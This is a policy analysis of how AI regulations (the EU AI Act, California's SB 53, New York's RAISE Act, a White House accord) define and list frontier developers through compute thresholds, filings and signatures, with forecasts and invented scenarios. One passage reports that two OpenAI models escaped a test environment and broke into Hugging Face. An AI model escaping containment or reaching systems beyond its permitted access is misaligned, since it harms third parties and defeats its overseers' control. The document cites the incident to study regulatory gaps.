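New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's. The Act uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

On identification, New York differs mainly by giving the work to a specific regulator, a new office in its Department of Financial Services. In a form of registration, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with this office that identifies the company and its owners. Each company still decides for itself whether it meets the definition, but the office will have a record of those that think they do.

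A filing duty is a modest improvement on pure self-assessment. If a well-known developer does not file, the office can notice and ask why without first examining the company's safety documents. The duty helps less with developers nobody has heard of. The office also does not issue a designation decision for each company, so a developer that disputes its status may get a clear answer only when the state tries to enforce the law against it.

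### A list by signature

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains no definitions. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and its commitments are voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so the accord's title does not refer to a particular level of ability.

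On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Nvidia is known mainly for making the chips that others use to train models. An accord can include any willing company, whereas a compute threshold for developers would not cover Nvidia's role as a chip supplier.

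Identifying developers by their signatures requires no measurement or investigation, and nobody can dispute whether a signatory meant to join. But a developer can stay out by not signing. None of the six companies is Chinese, although developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released influential models. The EU's code of practice also relies on signatures, but the AI Act applies to companies that refuse to sign. No comparable law covers developers that refuse to sign the accord.

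### The AI regimes side by side

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit listed | An individual model, though the list does not appear to be public yet | None; the law covers companies but creates no list | A company that files a disclosure statement | A company that signs |
| Quantity measured | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or an overall assessment by the Commission | Training compute above 10^26 operations; for the higher tier, also revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same as in California | None |
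| Who reports | The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that it will | Nobody reports a company's status; developers publish safety documents | A large frontier developer files with the state's new office | The company, by signing |
| Deadline for the authority's decision | None | No decision needed | No decision needed | No decision needed |
| Time to comply | None: duties begin when the model meets the threshold or, for a model designated below it, when the Commission informs the provider | None once a developer meets the definition | None once a developer meets the definition, from 1 January 2027 | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

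## Would the same method keep a list of AI developers accurate?

The case for copying designation from platforms to AI developers rests on five premises:

- the number behind the list tracks the risk;
- a regulator can observe that number before harm occurs;
- firms cross the threshold slowly compared with the procedure;
- firms report truthfully, or somebody can check their figures;
- the list stays short enough to supervise.

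All five hold reasonably well for online platforms, although some hold less well for Telegram, ChatGPT and the cloud services. For AI developers, the link between the number and the risk is weak and getting weaker, and a procedure as slow as the DSA's could not keep up.

### Does the number track the risk?

The DSA designates platforms by their number of users, which closely matches the harm they can do. A false rumour or a dangerous toy on a platform directly reaches only the people who use it, so the size of the audience is part of the harm. Training compute is an input used to make a model, and it is less closely related to how dangerous the model is.

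Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, identified 33 publicly disclosed models from twelve developers that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, which is the EU's threshold. The newest dates from mid-2025. Of the eight companies behind Bommasani and colleagues' examples of frontier models, three (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent) have no model among the 33. The oil company Saudi Aramco has one. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached the threshold, and some of those may come from the three missing companies. Still, a list based on the threshold would probably have omitted at least one developer that experts placed at the frontier.

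Like the falling cost of computing, better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that algorithms improve by about 400% a year and expected a given capability to become roughly ten times cheaper within 12 months. If 400% means a fourfold saving, a capability that takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP today will take 7.5 × 10^24 in a year, which is below the EU's threshold.

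Developers can also save training compute on purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated how much several techniques save:

- Reusing an existing model, for instance by distillation, can cut the compute by up to a factor of ten.
- Enlarging a trained model instead of starting from nothing saves 20% to 76%. At the upper figure, a model that would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP takes 9.6 × 10^24.
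- Spending 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer usually saves about a factor of 100 in training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26.

These estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes. The last technique is expensive to use, which matters much more for a chatbot with millions of users than for an attacker who needs only a few very good answers.

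Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to add the compute saved by techniques such as distillation back to a model's total, so a distilled model might be counted as using up to ten times its actual compute. This would close the gap that the Commission's guidelines leave for distilled models, but the regulator would have to find out which techniques a developer used and how much each one saved, which is much harder to check than a count of operations.

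The meaning of "training" is also becoming less clear. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the stages after pre-training once took about 1% of a model's training compute, and that by 2025 industry observers put the share at 10% to 20%. They list questions that a legal definition has to answer. If a model keeps learning while people use it, does the computation used to produce its answers count as training? If a listed model invents a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold, should the successor be listed too? Each question has many possible answers, and governments may choose different ones.

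Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better property of models to use than compute. A law could refer to dangerous abilities directly, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them. So compute is still useful as a first filter, if the regulator can add models that the filter misses. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as change the number.

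### Can a regulator see it before harm occurs?

A platform needs an audience before it can do much harm, and an audience takes time to grow. Training compute is in one respect an even better measure than a user count, because the developer knows it before the model exists. But as Caputo warns, compute predicts a model's ability less well when more of that ability comes from sources other than pre-training.

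User counts don't work at all for models that a developer keeps to itself. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post. According to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (虎嗅网, 2026), safety experts found OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let the training continue.

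The models had no public users, and because OpenAI was not preparing to release them, it is debatable whether the AI Act's duties applied to them. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident under the Act, but developers may not have to report future ones.

A list of companies would have covered both models, so the incident is evidence against listing only the models that a developer has released.

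### Do firms cross the threshold slowly enough?

The Commission took ten months to assess ChatGPT, and OpenAI then had four months to comply. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the growth in training compute at 4.6 times a year. If that trend held, the largest models would use about 5.9 times as much compute (4.6^(14/12)) when the duties began as when the Commission started its assessment 14 months earlier.

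A single developer can move faster still. The training run in the previous chapter's example used 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, so at a steady pace it would pass the EU's threshold after about 15 days. If a regulator then took the DMA's 45 working days to decide, it would finish around day 78, shortly before training ended. If the developer then had the DMA's six months to comply, its duties would begin more than five months after the model was complete.

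The AI Act avoids this problem because its duties do not wait for a decision.

### Can anyone check the figures?

Platforms have understated their user numbers, but outsiders can at least compare the figures with commercial traffic data. There is much less public evidence of training compute. Epoch AI rates its estimates as "high-precision" for only nine of 33 models. For many of the others, it had to estimate compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

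A regulator that can demand a developer's records also needs someone to check them. Uuk describes an open letter of November 2026 in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, writes that the meaning of "frontier" also still depends partly on providers' own criteria.

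One possible remedy is to make cloud companies report how much computing power their largest customers use. This is an inference from the platform cases, not a proposal in these sources. A developer could then hide a training run only if its supplier also gave a false figure. Reporting would not work for developers that own their data centres, such as Google, but a regulator is least likely to overlook those developers.

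### How long would the list be?

The Commission supervises 28 services under the DSA and seven gatekeepers under the DMA. Whether an AI list would stay that short depends on what it counts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models above several thresholds up to 2028.

They first projected the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to multiply by about 4.1 each year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30% to train models released in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this compute among large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when the few largest models took most of it. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts, with the range they expected to contain the true value nine times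 out of ten.

| End of year | All models so far above 10^25 FLOP | All models so far above 10^26 FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

For 2020 through 2023, every actual count fell within the method's predicted range. This is encouraging but not a strong test, because the method was fitted to data from the same years. The database includes only notable models, so the true numbers are probably higher. But some of the models will never reach the EU market, and it is unclear whether the AI Act covers image and video generators.

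Epoch AI separately forecast about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. It expected more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 forecast of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts use the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

The actual count was about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and 33 a little later that year, which is compatible with the forecast of 45 for December. Epoch AI's list has no newer models, so it cannot be used to check the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026. The starting point is also uncertain because Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models. If all of them were over the threshold, the mid-2025 total would already have been 55.

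The AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 people. Each person would supervise about two models if there were 77, and about four if there were 165. That would be hard to manage if every model needed its own evaluation. But one company often makes several models, and a list of the twelve developers behind Epoch AI's 33 models would be about as long as the DMA's.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier

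Kumar and Manning also examined thresholds that rise with the largest training run. Every three months, a regulator could identify the model trained with the most compute so far and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much. If the largest had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for the next quarter would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The forecast for a relative threshold is stable, at 14 to 16 new models a year. The other columns of the table are cumulative totals, so they are not directly comparable. Their medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A relative threshold would therefore cut the new work in 2028 by about two thirds, a smaller reduction than comparing 165 with 15 suggests.

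The AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out. The think tank wants the US Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, to develop a definition that changes over time and is based on capabilities relevant to the risks. That would avoid the faults of using compute as the measure, but somebody would have to keep the tests up to date.

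The main objection to a relative threshold is that a dangerous model does not become safe when somebody trains a larger one. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon in 2026, it can still do so in 2028. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice of threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being near the frontier. A relative threshold works well for unfamiliar risks, which are likely to appear first in the most advanced models, but badly for known dangers.

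One company could also change the threshold for everybody else. Suppose the largest model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and five rivals are training models with 10^26 each. If the leader then trains one with 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and the five rivals' next models of 10^26 FLOP fall below it. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. A law could reduce these effects by keeping each model on the list for a fixed period after it enters, and by retaining an absolute threshold for the most dangerous abilities. Both suggestions are inferences from the objections, and neither has been tried.

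Ball raises a different problem. Even a threshold that adjusts over time depends on a clear definition of a single model, and developers already change their models' weights almost weekly. If models start to learn continuously, there may be no obvious point at which one model ends and another begins.

### Listing companies instead

Ball therefore prefers to regulate firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan developed this argument in detail, comparing AI with finance. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure elsewhere in the bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so the law regulates much of the business as a whole. It makes sense to regulate drugs one by one because a drug changes little after a regulator approves it.

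Many risks in AI development also come from the company more than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below a threshold on its own. A list of companies can cover all of these risks, as well as models that are never released. It also matters less where one model ends and another begins, because a listed company could report on all its models at regular intervals.

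Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to identify companies by what they spend, but they also discuss mixed tests. For example, a law could cover all of a company's activities if the company had trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. California's law has roughly this structure, which keeps the benefits of regulating a company but brings back the difficulty of measuring compute.

A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long treated companies under common control as one business, and that so few companies are at the frontier that any such trick would be obvious. The DMA, for example, already defines a company as the whole corporate group. Their answer is convincing for well-known developers but less so for a newcomer that nobody is watching.

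A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large developers would not be enough then, and admit they have no very good answer. They maintain that the leading firms would still need special rules because their models would be the first to show new kinds of risk. Their argument is a good reason to keep a list of companies, but not to rely on it alone.

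The set of companies can also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year. At that rate, a company's compute spending would rise from $250 million to $1 billion in twelve months. The test that Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted counts planned spending, so a fast-growing company would enter the list before it had spent the money.

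### Four invented developers

Four invented companies show where each of the three EU procedures would go wrong if lawmakers extended it to AI services in general but kept its measure and deadlines. An accurate list would include a company from the start of its first frontier training run until it gave up frontier development.

| Developer | DSA-style procedure | DMA-style procedure | AI Act-style procedure |
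|---|---|---|---|
| Holm, a newcomer that crosses the threshold in one training run | Changes too late | Changes too late | No fault, if Holm reports honestly |
| Beck, whose cheap model matches the frontier | Omits it | Probably omits it | Omits it at first, then may add it late |
| Garth, which uses its model only internally | Omits it | Omits it | Omits it |
| Rigg, which stops training frontier models | Wrongly includes it for almost two years | Wrongly includes it for about a year and a half | Wrongly includes its old model for as long as it is on sale |

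**Holm** starts its first large training run on 1 March 2027. The run uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days and passes 10^25 FLOP on the fifth day. Holm releases the model on 1 July. Its chatbot has 10 million EU users that month and gains 15 million each month after that, so it averages 47.5 million over the second half of the year.

Under the DSA-style procedure, Holm publishes this figure in mid-January 2028. If the regulator decides in two months, as it did with Shein, the duties begin in mid-July 2028. If it takes ten months, as it did with ChatGPT, they begin in mid-March 2029. By then, Holm has had a frontier model on the market for 12 to 20 months without the stricter duties.

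The DMA-style presumption needs three full years above the threshold, from 2028 to 2030. After notification, the decision and six months to comply, the duties would begin in November 2031. The regulator could instead open an investigation in January 2028 and, if it met the 12-month target, apply the duties from July 2029. Under the AI Act-style procedure, Holm must notify the regulator within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold, so it would probably notify before training starts. The duties would begin in the first week of the training run.

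Beck uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to distil a model from a competitor's and releases it on 1 September 2027. The model performs as well as the best ones. Beck has no chatbot of its own and sells access to 12,000 European businesses, whose customers do not count as Beck's users, so the DSA-style list omits it. If Beck had offered a free app and attracted 60 million people, the same procedure would have listed it, however little compute it used. User numbers can therefore identify some developers that a compute threshold misses.

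The DMA-style procedure lets the regulator investigate a company below the thresholds, as it did with AWS and Azure. But those services belonged to existing gatekeepers. Beck is small, so the regulator would struggle to show that it had a significant impact and a lasting position. The AI Act-style procedure offers a better chance, because Beck's 12,000 business customers would meet the reach criterion and the expert panel could send an alert. If the panel voted in December and the regulator needed another three months, the duties would begin in March 2028, half a year after the release, but either could take longer.

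**Garth** trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2027, fifty times the EU's threshold. It never releases the model and uses it to design its successor and to trade on financial markets, an example that Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss. Garth has no users, so the DSA-style and DMA-style procedures have nothing to count. The AI Act-style procedure also omits Garth, because the model is not on the market and Garth sells no service that depends on it. California's definition would cover Garth because it refers to training, not release, but Garth would have to apply that definition to itself.

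**Rigg** is already on all three lists when it stops developing frontier models on 30 June 2027. It keeps its chatbot running on a model it trained earlier with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The chatbot averages 60 million EU users in the first half of 2027, then 52, 44 and 38 million in the next three half-years. Its first full year below 45 million is 2028, so the DSA-style regulator removes Rigg in January 2029 and the duties end that May. Under the DMA-style procedure, Rigg can ask for removal at any time, but its yearly average is 56 million in 2027 and doesn't fall to 41 million until 2028, so it could leave in early 2029.

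Under the AI Act-style procedure, Rigg's model may never leave the category, because a model's training compute can't fall the way a platform's user count can. The model would lose its classification only if the regulator raised the threshold above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or if Rigg withdrew it from sale. Keeping it classified may be right for the model, which is as dangerous as before, but it is wrong for a list meant to show which companies are at the frontier.

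Giving the DSA-style procedure a compute threshold would therefore only replace some errors with others. If half-yearly reports had to include unreleased models, the regulator could find Garth, and find Holm sooner. It would still miss Beck, and it could not remove Rigg from the list.

The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted does better with three of the four companies. If Holm plans to spend $1.5 billion in 2027, the test covers it from 1 January, two months before training begins. Garth also qualifies through its spending, whether or not it has users. If Rigg spends $1.2 billion in 2027 before it stops, it stays covered through 2028 because the test also counts the previous year's spending. The test still misses Beck, which has spent perhaps $60 million. A regulator could list Beck only if it had the power to add companies based on their models' performance, and somebody would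 first have to notice how good Beck's model was.
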